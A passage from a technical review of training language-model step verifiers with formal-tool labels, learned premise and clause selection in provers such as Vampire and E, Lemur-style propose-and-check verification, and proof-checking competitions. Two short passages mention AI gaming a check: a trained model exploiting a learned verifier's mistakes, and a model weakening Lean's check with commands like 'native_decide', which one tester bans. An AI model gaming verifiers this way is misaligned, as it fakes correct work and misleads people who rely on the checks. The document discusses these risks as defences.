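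The clearest gain came on ProcessBench, where people had marked the first wrong step in maths solutions. With FoVer training, the probability that a verifier scored a random correct step above a random incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. Kamoi and colleagues give no figures on this test for training on human or sampled labels.

This training may help less as models improve. On five of the 12 benchmarks, it raised Llama's average score from 75.3% to 80.8%, but raised the newer Qwen 3 4B's only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

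### Why should formal practice help with English?

Training on labelled strings of symbols improved the FoVer verifier's judgment of English sentences. This wasn't an obvious result, since earlier researchers had trained models to write symbolic proofs and found little transfer to ordinary reasoning without extra measures. Kamoi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the form of the output. Their verifier answers "correct" or "incorrect" whatever the input looks like, so training doesn't push the model towards writing symbols.

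That explains why the training does little damage. The training probably helps because the models could already recognize many bad inferences and learned to do so consistently when asked for a verdict. A random quarter of the data (10,000 steps) worked about as well as all of it, and training on either kind of problem alone gave most of the gain. Both results fit this explanation better than the idea that the models learned logic from scratch.

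One of the timetable puzzles shows the transfer. The task is to work out when Sarah could have visited an art show, given that she was at the office from 11am to 2pm. One solution wrongly gave 11am to 2pm as the only option that fitted. The untrained Llama verifier scored this step 0.94, and the trained one scored it 0.06.

Scoring every step more strictly can't explain the ProcessBench gains, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the order of the steps. Some of the gain could come from practice with the question format, which the untrained models knew only from their instructions. Training another verifier on the same steps with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from this practice.

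Strictness causes some errors. When a maths solution rounded 245/45 to 5.44, the trained verifier lowered its score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68. Isabelle would correctly reject 245/45 = 5.44 as an exact equation, but a reader would accept the rounding, which didn't affect the answer.

### Lean labels for proofs written in English

A later experiment compared formal and human labels more fairly. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to prove theorems in English and pair each step with a Lean step. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. Lean then checked the Lean steps, and each English step received the label of its paired Lean step. The first failing step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so step 3 in the example above would be labeled incorrect, though FoVer would label it correct.

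A Lean step can fail even when the corresponding English step is correct, for instance because of a syntax error. The team therefore used a second model call to sort the failures and kept only incorrect proofs whose first error seemed mathematical. This left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labeled steps. The verifier is given only the English half of each proof.

The team trained two copies of Qwen3-4B with the same reinforcement-learning procedure and number of updates, one on these labels and one on PRM800K. Each benchmark measures accuracy differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

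| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (the team's own) | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% | 78.3% |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 86.0% |
| ProcessBench | 74.3% | 83.0% | 74.9% | 84.7% |
| PRMBench | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% | 48.6% |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% | 85.4% |

Lean labels gave better results than human labels on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, ProcessBench, human labels scored 8.1 points higher. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and its annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it made the solution invalid. Lean rejects any step that isn't fully justified.

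The advantage may come from training on proofs rather than from the labels. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a final answer, while the LeanPRM data and several of these benchmarks consist of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model, a comparison that would have separated the two effects.

The labels are also much less accurate than a reader might expect from a Lean check. Claude Opus 5 re-examined 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of the 30 to be sound in each class. Some of those may be errors that Claude missed, but the team believes most are correct steps that failed in Lean for formal reasons. Lean's verdict on the formal step is reliable, but the labels also depend on the less reliable assumption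 that the formal step and the English sentence succeed or fail together.

Training a third copy of the model on final answers instead of step labels improved its problem solving but did not improve its verification. Its accuracy on new final-answer problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score as a verifier on LeanPRM-Bench was 48.3%, within 0.1 percentage points of the untrained model's.

### VeriBound's guarantee

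Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain FoVer's transfer with a theorem. It gives an upper limit on a verifier's average error on new tasks, which holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of training steps:

test error ≤ training error + Δ + D + 2DL + √((KL + log(4√m/δ)) / 2m) + 2R

- Δ is the share of training steps that the formal tool labels wrongly.
- D is the total variation distance between training and test steps, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of steps.
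- L measures how sharply the verifier's score can change between similar steps.
- KL measures how far the trained verifier has moved from a distribution fixed before training, and m is the number of training steps.
- R measures how well models of this kind can fit random labels.

The theorem assumes that the loss is between 0 and 1, that the training steps are independent draws from one distribution, and that the formal tool's labels change smoothly as steps change. The last two assumptions fit FoVer badly because steps from one solution depend on each other, and changing a single "<" to ">" can make a valid step invalid.

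D is the bigger problem. FoVer trains on formulas and is tested on English, and a few lines of code could tell the two apart almost perfectly. That puts D close to 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is no higher than about 100%. R has a similar effect, because a network with billions of parameters can probably memorize random labels for 40,000 steps. So the theorem, which would apply best when training and test steps look alike, doesn't explain FoVer's transfer, which is interesting because the steps look different.

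Rahman and Alsharari report that the bound is on average 1.9 times the measured error, but their figures don't match their formula. None of the formula's terms can be negative, so the bound cannot be smaller than D, yet they list a bound of 0.252 for D = 0.30. The reported values must come from a different calculation, so they aren't evidence that the theorem is tight.

A bound of twice the true error would be too loose for most practical choices, such as deciding between verifiers with error rates of 8% and 10%. Estimating D also requires a sample of the new task, and anyone with one could label a few hundred steps and measure the error directly.

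### Four proposals from the VCoT-Bench study

FoVer trains models to judge steps. Xie and Wang suggest using steps to train models that write proofs. At the end of *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, they make four proposals:

- Use the lifted proofs, which restate Z3's hidden steps as Verus code, as training data.
- Remove more and more of the surrounding proof during training, so that the model can't copy nearby patterns.
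- Give extra weight to assertions, the type of step on which models scored lowest.
- Reward correct intermediate steps as well as final success, especially in the middle of a proof.

They didn't test any of these proposals, which rest on a reading of the benchmark scores that is doubtful in places. The low scores on assertions came largely from faulty Verus syntax, so extra weight on assertions might mostly teach syntax. Only 150 programs have lifted proofs, so training on them would leave few or none for testing.

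Nobody seems to have published a test of the first proposal. The most similar work is *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), which describes a model for proofs about the seL4 kernel. The model's training examples alternate Isabelle proof commands with explanations of each step, but they don't come from a solver's record.

The fourth proposal has attracted more work. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun score each tactic in a failed proof. Tactics before the first error get one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. The model receives these scores along with the usual reward for the whole proof. With 64 attempts per theorem, training raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, but left it at about 19% on ProofNet, a collection of university-level theorems. Kim and Yun report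 that step scores beat whole-proof rewards in most settings. The gains may be small because a valid tactic that leads nowhere earns the same score as a useful one.

Ma and colleagues tested intermediate steps in a way that allows for different proofs. In their hints-only task, they inserted each invariant or assertion from a reference proof into the model's program as a hidden assertion, and the model earned credit for each one the verifier could prove from the model's own hints. For the index loop, a model that writes 0 ≤ i ≤ n would get credit for the reference invariant i ≤ n, because the first implies the second. The hidden assertions made little difference, since in the hints-only task, the only one that used them, the graded reward beat a pass-or-fail reward by 1.5 points.

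*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) presents TopoVerus, the closest test of the proposals in Verus itself. TopoVerus is built on the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ. Given a failed proof and Verus's error message, the model writes a concrete counterexample, a repair plan and a new proof. Part of its reward depends on writing invariants in a sensible order. In a binary search, for example, the bounds on "low" should come before the claim that everything to the left of position "low" is smaller than the target, because that claim makes sense only once "low" is known to lie inside the array.

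To find these dependencies, the team took the invariants from a verified proof and determined which subsets can be shown to hold through every pass of the loop without the other invariants. Invariant v depends on u if every such subset containing v also contains u. The extra reward is the share of reference invariants that the model wrote, multiplied by the share of dependencies it put in the right order.

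| Training | Repaired in one run (471 problems) |
|---|---|
| Imitation, ordinary explanations | 39.3% |
| Imitation, with counterexamples | 50.5% |
| Then reinforcement, pass or fail | 53.7% |
| Then reinforcement, with credit for invariants and their order | 61.6% |

The 7.9-point gain from the last change is the best evidence so far that intermediate rewards help with Verus, but about 6.4 of those points come from one collection, ObfsBench, whose 266 problems have disguised variable names. On the 15 HumanEval problems, the number solved fell from four to three.

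TopoVerus also doesn't reward correct steps in the sense Xie and Wang meant. It matches the model's invariants to the reference by the words and symbols they share, so a slightly wrong invariant can earn credit and a correct one in an unusual form can go unrewarded. Sun and colleagues note that the method covers only loop invariants, so it doesn't test the proposal about assertions.

### Is a solver's route worth copying?

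The main objection to training a language model on solver steps is that Z3 already finds them quickly, makes few mistakes, and has to find them again anyway when Verus checks the program. A model that learned to write these steps would do the same work more slowly and less reliably. A model is more useful for writing the invariants and lemmas that Z3 can't find.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises a related objection to process reward models: a learned step verifier brings back the problems that automatic checks had removed, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, and it is hard to see why the verifier gave a particular score. The paper recommends testing each step with a program where possible. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) uses such tests to train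 a model that reasons in English but also writes each step in a structured form that a tool such as Z3 can check. The model earns the full reward only if every step passes.

The usual reply is that most arguments have no formal version, so learned verifiers have to judge them. If training on formal steps makes a verifier better at this, the solver has helped with arguments it can't check itself. That is a good reason to collect labels from formal tools, but a weaker reason to teach a model to write the solver's steps, since FoVer and LeanPRM needed only verdicts on steps that language models had written.

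So far the evidence covers maths, logic, short exam questions and puzzles, many of which someone could formalize with enough effort. The improvement is also modest on Olympiad problems, where it would matter most. Given 16 attempts at a problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

General-purpose language models can also serve as verifiers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) reports that simply prompting a language model to judge answers often worked less well than fine-tuning one. In the LeanPRM comparison, however, Claude Fable 5.1 beat the trained 4-billion-parameter verifier on all five benchmarks without any training for the task, by 19 points on the Olympiad proofs. The small verifier should need much less compute, which matters when a training run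 requires millions of step scores. Nobody has yet shown that labels from a formal tool would improve a verifier that starts from a model as strong as Fable.

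## Learned components inside and beside a prover

In the training experiments, symbolic tools helped improve language models. Learned components can also help symbolic tools by choosing which facts, clauses, settings or invariants a prover tries, while fixed rules still determine what counts as proved.

### What a bad choice can cost

Blaauwbroek and colleagues note that such choices typically affect a prover's speed, not the correctness of its results. If a neural network steers Vampire towards a useless clause, Vampire derives extra clauses that are valid but useless, and may run out of time. The network can't make it derive an invalid clause, because the code that applies the inference rules doesn't depend on the network's scores.

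Completeness is easier to lose, because the prover may never select a clause that the network always ranks last, even if every proof needs it. FindProof, one of the provers in TPTP's *Entrants' System Descriptions* (2026), prevents this by selecting the oldest waiting equation at regular intervals, whatever its score. Vampire's network-guided runs use only the network's ranking. This hardly matters with a ten-second limit, since no search gets through all its clauses in that time.

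A bad choice can also make a negative answer wrong. Suppose a learned selector keeps "Every cat is a reptile" and "Max is a cat" but leaves out "No reptile is furry". The prover can't show that Max isn't furry, and it can even construct a situation in which he is. If it reported that the conclusion doesn't follow, it would be wrong about the original problem. FindProof therefore reports that formulas are satisfiable only when its settings have discarded nothing that a proof might need.

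An accepted proof can still be worthless if the learned component has changed the theorem or the trusted code has a bug. Vampire has more than 80 main options, and an unusual combination may run code that its developers have rarely tested. A language model can also weaken Lean's check with a command such as "native_decide", which makes a proof depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. On a forum for Lean users, Hatfield (2026) describes a test of AI-written proofs that bans 19 such terms and lists the axioms behind each proof.

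### Selecting premises from a library

Learned premise selection is more than twenty years old. In 2003, a project on the Mizar library of formal mathematics released about 30,000 problems for provers. It also trained a simple statistical classifier to predict, from the symbols in a goal, which library facts would help prove it. Later selectors found the earlier theorems most similar to the goal and recommended the facts used to prove them.

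Similarity depends on how much each shared symbol counts. Blaauwbroek and colleagues describe a weighting that search engines also use:

weight of a symbol = log (number of facts in the library / number of facts containing the symbol)

In a library of 100,000 facts, a plus sign that occurs in 20,000 of them has a weight of log 5, or about 1.6. A symbol for binary search trees that occurs in 50 has a weight of log 2,000, or about 7.6. Two statements that share the search-tree symbol therefore count as much more similar than two that share only the plus sign.

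Counting symbols ignores most of a formula's meaning. A formula and its negation look almost identical because they contain nearly the same symbols. The MaLARea system added features based on meaning by building small finite examples and recording which formulas were true in each, so a formula and its negation always differed. It also alternated between proving theorems and retraining its selector on the new proofs.

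*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) reports that provers with learned guidance solved about 75% of Mizar problems when they received only the facts used in the human proof, and about 60% when they had to choose from everything earlier in the library. The 15-point difference gives a rough idea of how much premise selection matters. A perfect selector might gain more than that, because the facts a person used aren't always the best ones for a prover.

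### The clause-selection loop

Vampire and E both keep two sets of clauses, a waiting set and an active set. At the start, all the clauses are waiting. The prover then repeats the same steps:

1. Select one waiting clause and move it to the active set.
2. Apply the inference rules to this clause and the clauses already active.
3. Add the conclusions to the waiting set.
4. Stop if one of them is the empty clause. Otherwise, return to step 1.

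One example is the refutation from the start of this reference, in which everything is P or Q and the goal is to prove that something is R. Suppose the prover always selects the clause with the fewest symbols (not counting "not" and "or") and breaks ties by selecting the oldest.

| Round | Clause selected | New clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not R(a) | – |
| 2 | P(x) or Q(x) | – |
| 3 | not P(x), or R(x) | not P(a); Q(x) or R(x) |
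| 4 | not P(a) | Q(a) |
| 5 | Q(a) | – |
| 6 | not Q(x), or R(x) | not Q(a); P(x) or R(x); R(a) |
| 7 | not Q(a) | P(a); the empty clause |

The best order takes six rounds, because the proof needs all four starting clauses and at least two intermediate ones. If the prover selects "Q(x) or R(x)" and "not Q(x), or R(x)" early, it derives R(x), which contradicts "not R(a)". One wasted round is harmless here, but Vampire can generate millions of clauses within seconds, and most never contribute to a proof.

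Provers have traditionally selected clauses by alternating between two rules, one favouring short clauses and the other favouring old ones. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) replaces both rules in Vampire with a neural network. Before the search begins, one part of the network computes a list of numbers for each starting clause and symbol. This computation uses only how the symbols are connected, so renaming them makes no difference. During the search, a second part computes numbers for each new clause from its parents and the inference rule that produced it, and a third computes numbers from the symbols in the clause. A final part combines these with 12 simple features, including age and length, into a single score. Vampire selects the waiting clause with the highest score.

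The training data come from Vampire's own successful proofs. For each moment when Vampire selected a clause, a record lists the waiting clauses and marks those that ended up in the proof. Training treats the scores as if they determined the probability of selecting each clause:

probability of C = e^(score of C) / sum of e^(score of D) over all waiting clauses D

After round 3 in the table, the waiting clauses are "not Q(x), or R(x)", "not P(a)" and "Q(x) or R(x)". If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The proof found in this run uses the first two, so training raises their probabilities and lowers the third's, even though the third clause leads to the shorter proof. The network can learn only from proofs that Vampire happened to find, which is one reason to repeat the cycle of proving and training about 25 times.

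### Gains in Vampire and E

With about ten seconds per problem, Vampire's default strategy solved 20% more unseen TPTP problems when guided by Suda's best network. On problems that both versions solved, the guided version needed 5.5 times fewer selections on average. The network used about 11.6 billion of the 30 billion processor instructions allowed per run, but its better selections more than made up for this. In a longer experiment, guided Vampire solved 130 problems with the highest difficulty rating, including 49 that no prover had solved before, according to TPTP's records.

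Chvalovský and colleagues then trained a separate network on each of four collections, three of which come from proof assistants. The percentages are for problems outside the training data, except for TPTP, where the team trained on every problem.

| Source of the problems | Default Vampire | With a network trained on that source |
|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 54.9% | 70.1% |
| Mizar | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| Isabelle | 43.6% | 54.3% |
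| Rocq (CoqHammer) | 8.0% | 15.4% |

These gains didn't carry over to other collections, where a fully trained network usually made Vampire perform worse than its default. The one apparent exception was a TPTP-trained network that helped on Mizar, but its advantage disappeared when the team removed the Mizar problems that TPTP contains. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle how each collection encodes its problems, and learn little about proving theorems in general. That would resemble the shortcuts BERT learned on generated logic problems, except that a shortcut in Vampire can only waste time.

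Training one network on all four collections solved most of the problem. The training took 17 days, and the network achieved 95% to 101% of the specialised networks' results. A company that wants such guidance on its own verification conditions should therefore probably include some of those conditions in the training data.

Learned guidance can make up for a less efficient set of inference rules. Vampire normally uses an ordering of terms to rule out many redundant inferences. Without these restrictions, it solved 40.4% of the TPTP problems. Adding guidance from a trained network raised this to 61.3%, which is more than Vampire solved with its default settings and no guidance.

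ENIGMA is the best-known learned guidance for E. Its first version described a clause by counting short paths of symbols, such as the path from "equals" to "plus" to "zero" in the equation "X plus zero equals X". A classifier learned to separate clauses that had appeared in proofs from clauses that E had selected but not used in a proof. In *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (2019), Jakubův and Urban reported that this kind of guidance improved a single E strategy on the Mizar library by 70%. Suda compares ENIGMA with the Vampire network and notes that ENIGMA works best when E keeps using its ordinary selection rules, while the Vampire network works alone.

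All the results so far concern pure first-order logic, but verification conditions usually involve arithmetic as well. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (Suda, 2021) describes an earlier network for Vampire that gave a 41% improvement on part of SMT-LIB, the standard problem library for SMT solvers. The network evaluated a clause by its derivation, including which built-in facts about arithmetic and other theories the derivation had used.

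### Choosing strategies, and the 2026 champion

A strategy is a complete group of settings for a prover. Since different strategies solve different problems, provers run many in turn or in parallel, and developers use past results to choose the order. E's developer has thoroughly tested about 1,615 strategies and included 420 in the current version. E sorts problems into classes by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether they contain equations. For each class, the schedule begins with the strategy that solved the most problems, and each later strategy is the one that solved the most of those remaining.

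The 2026 version of Prover9 uses a small decision tree to choose among 96 strategies. Its developers expected it to solve about a third more problems than the 2009 version. The new version also searches on several processor cores and selects premises, so the decision tree accounts for only part of the expected gain.

Learned clause selection adds less to a large portfolio of strategies than to a single strategy. Chvalovský and colleagues built a portfolio of five strategies that together solved 10,719 TPTP problems. With a network trained for it, the first strategy alone solved 11,264, more than all five had solved without networks. With networks for all five, the portfolio solved 12,207, which is 13.9% more than it had solved without them.

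After 20 days of automatic searching for further strategies, the advantage was smaller still. The unguided search produced 569 strategies that covered 12,720 problems, and adding the guided strategies increased the number of problems covered by only 4.1%. The guided strategies helped much more when time was short. With about 12 seconds of processor time per problem, the combined portfolio solved 76.1%, and the unguided one solved 67.8%. The team fitted both portfolios to the same problems it measured them on, so the gains on new problems could differ.

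Vampire 5.0.1, which won CASC-J13, used several of these networks. According to its system description, the team trained them on TPTP and checked during training that they also beat the baseline on held-out problems. In the TPTP run log, Vampire starts seven strategies at once, three of which specify a network file. Those three each have a limit of 135 to 142 billion instructions, about a thousand times the limit for the other four. The quick strategies therefore solve easy problems while the guided ones work on hard ones.

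Nobody seems to have published the champion's score with its networks turned off. The logged run had seven cores for three minutes, or 21 minutes of processor time. The combined portfolio takes roughly half an hour to finish, so the benefit at the competition was probably closer to 4% than to the 12% measured with a short limit.

### Lemur: a language model proposes, a verifier checks

A clause-selection network must be small because it has to score thousands of clauses in a few seconds. Vampire's networks have about 250,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. A language model is too slow to select clauses, but it can make harder suggestions that are needed less often. In AoA, for example, GPT-5.5 divides a goal into pieces for a hammer.

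Lemur, which Wu, Barrett and Narodytska introduced in 2023, applies this idea to program verification. It consists of a few rules that its authors proved sound. The procedure begins with the assertion to prove as its current goal:

- **Propose.** The language model suggests a statement q about some point in the program, such as a loop invariant.
- **Test whether q helps.** The verifier tries to prove the current goal while assuming q. If it succeeds, q becomes the new goal.
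- **Test whether q is true.** The verifier tries to prove q. If it succeeds, the earlier goal is proved too.
- **Repair or backtrack.** If a test fails, the model revises q, or the procedure abandons q and returns to the earlier goal.

If the verifier finds a real run that violates the original assertion, the procedure reports a bug. Here is a small program to try the rules on:

```
assume n ≥ 0
x := n
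y := 0
while y < n:
    x := x - 1
    y := y + 1
assert x = 0
```

Suppose the model makes three suggestions about the moment just before each test of the loop condition.

| Suggestion | Does the assertion follow from it? | Is it always true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y < n | Yes | No, it fails at once when n = 0 | Rejected |
| x + y = n | Not proved: x = −2, y = 5 and n = 3 would fit | Not tested | Rejected |
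| x + y = n and y ≤ n | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

The first suggestion passes the first test only because, if y were always less than n, the loop would never end, so the program would never reach the assertion and could not violate it. The second test shows that this suggestion is false. The second suggestion is true but too weak to rule out a state in which y has passed n.

The third suggestion passes both tests. When the loop ends, y is at least n and at most n, so y = n and x = 0. The suggestion holds at the start because n + 0 = n and 0 ≤ n. Each pass takes 1 from x and adds 1 to y, which leaves x + y unchanged. A pass begins only if y < n, so y is still at most n afterwards.

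A poor language model can slow Lemur down or leave it without an answer, but it can't cause Lemur to verify an incorrect program, because a sound verifier tests the model's output. The same is true of any system that tests a model's output this way.

### Tactics extracted from existing proofs

Lemur calls a language model for every program. *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* uses one in advance, to extract reusable tactics from existing Rocq proofs. The tactics then run without a language model. A proof agent solved 101 of 200 theorems with CoqHammer and 111 with a version that included the extracted tactics.

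The increase of ten theorems is encouraging, but its reliability depends on how many theorems the new tactics gained and lost. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if they gained ten and lost none, but a plausible one if they gained 25 and lost 15. A fixed set of tactics may also work better on the projects it came from than on others, as the clause-selection networks did.

### Checking the prover's own work

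Everything above relies on the prover applying its rules correctly. Hammers avoid this reliance by rebuilding the proof inside a proof assistant. CoqHammer keeps only the facts that the external prover used, and Rocq's own tactics prove the goal again from those facts. In effect, the external prover serves as a very accurate premise selector. However, Rocq's tactics sometimes can't find a proof that the stronger external prover could.

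Another option is to check the prover's actual steps. In a 2025 case study, Petković Komel, Rawson and Suda extended Vampire to output its proofs in a form that Dedukti, a small proof checker, can verify. The user then has to trust Dedukti and the translation of the problem, but not Vampire's large, highly optimised search code.

CASC tests the structure of each proof. As Sutcliffe explains, a proof must start from formulas in the problem, contain no circular reasoning and, if it is a proof by contradiction, end in falsehood. These tests don't establish that every step is valid. That harder task was the subject of ProoVer, a new competition for proof checkers held alongside CASC-J13. Under the rules announced in *ProoVer-2026* (2026), each checker received 100 proofs and had 30 seconds for each. Half were valid, and the other half, which the organisers called "evil", contained deliberate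 errors.

Most checkers gave an ordinary step's premises and conclusion to a prover such as E. Some searched for counterexamples at the same time, so that they could reject an invalid step instead of just failing to prove it.

Steps that introduce a new name need separate treatment. A prover may start from "for every number x there is a larger number", introduce a function f, and write "f(x) is larger than x". This doesn't strictly follow, because f doesn't appear in the original statement, so an ordinary entailment test would reject it. The step is still safe if f is new and its value can depend on x. A flawed proof might instead contain "c is larger than x", where c is a fixed number. Then c would be larger than every number, including itself, which would soon lead to a contradiction. The developer of a checker called ProofGuard reported that it found an error of this kind at step 219 of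 a 223-step sample proof in about 12 seconds.

A correct verification earned one point, accepting a flawed proof lost ten, and answering "unknown" lost none. If p is a checker's probability that a proof is valid, accepting it gains p − 10(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%, so several teams designed their checkers to answer "unknown" whenever a step remained undecided.

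A checker that calls E or Vampire still depends on that prover being sound. GAPT instead uses its own small prover and combines the checked steps into one complete formal proof. Its developers had expected it to struggle with long proofs, but TU Wien Informatics reports that it was named the best proof checker. According to ProoVer, entrants could also contribute test proofs, both correct and flawed. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) says that the group's checker VaLeaDate won an award for the most valuable benchmark contribution, though TU Wien Informatics gives the award a different name.

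Thorough checking can take a lot of computing time. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered its propositional solver Mallob in that year's SAT competition both with and without proof checking during the search. The checked version was significantly weaker overall, but it also used a different underlying solver, so checking may not account for the whole difference. Twee, a prover for equations, reduces the time needed by calling its proof kernel only when it adds an equation to its active set. Most candidate equations never reach that set, so Twee doesn't build proofs for them.
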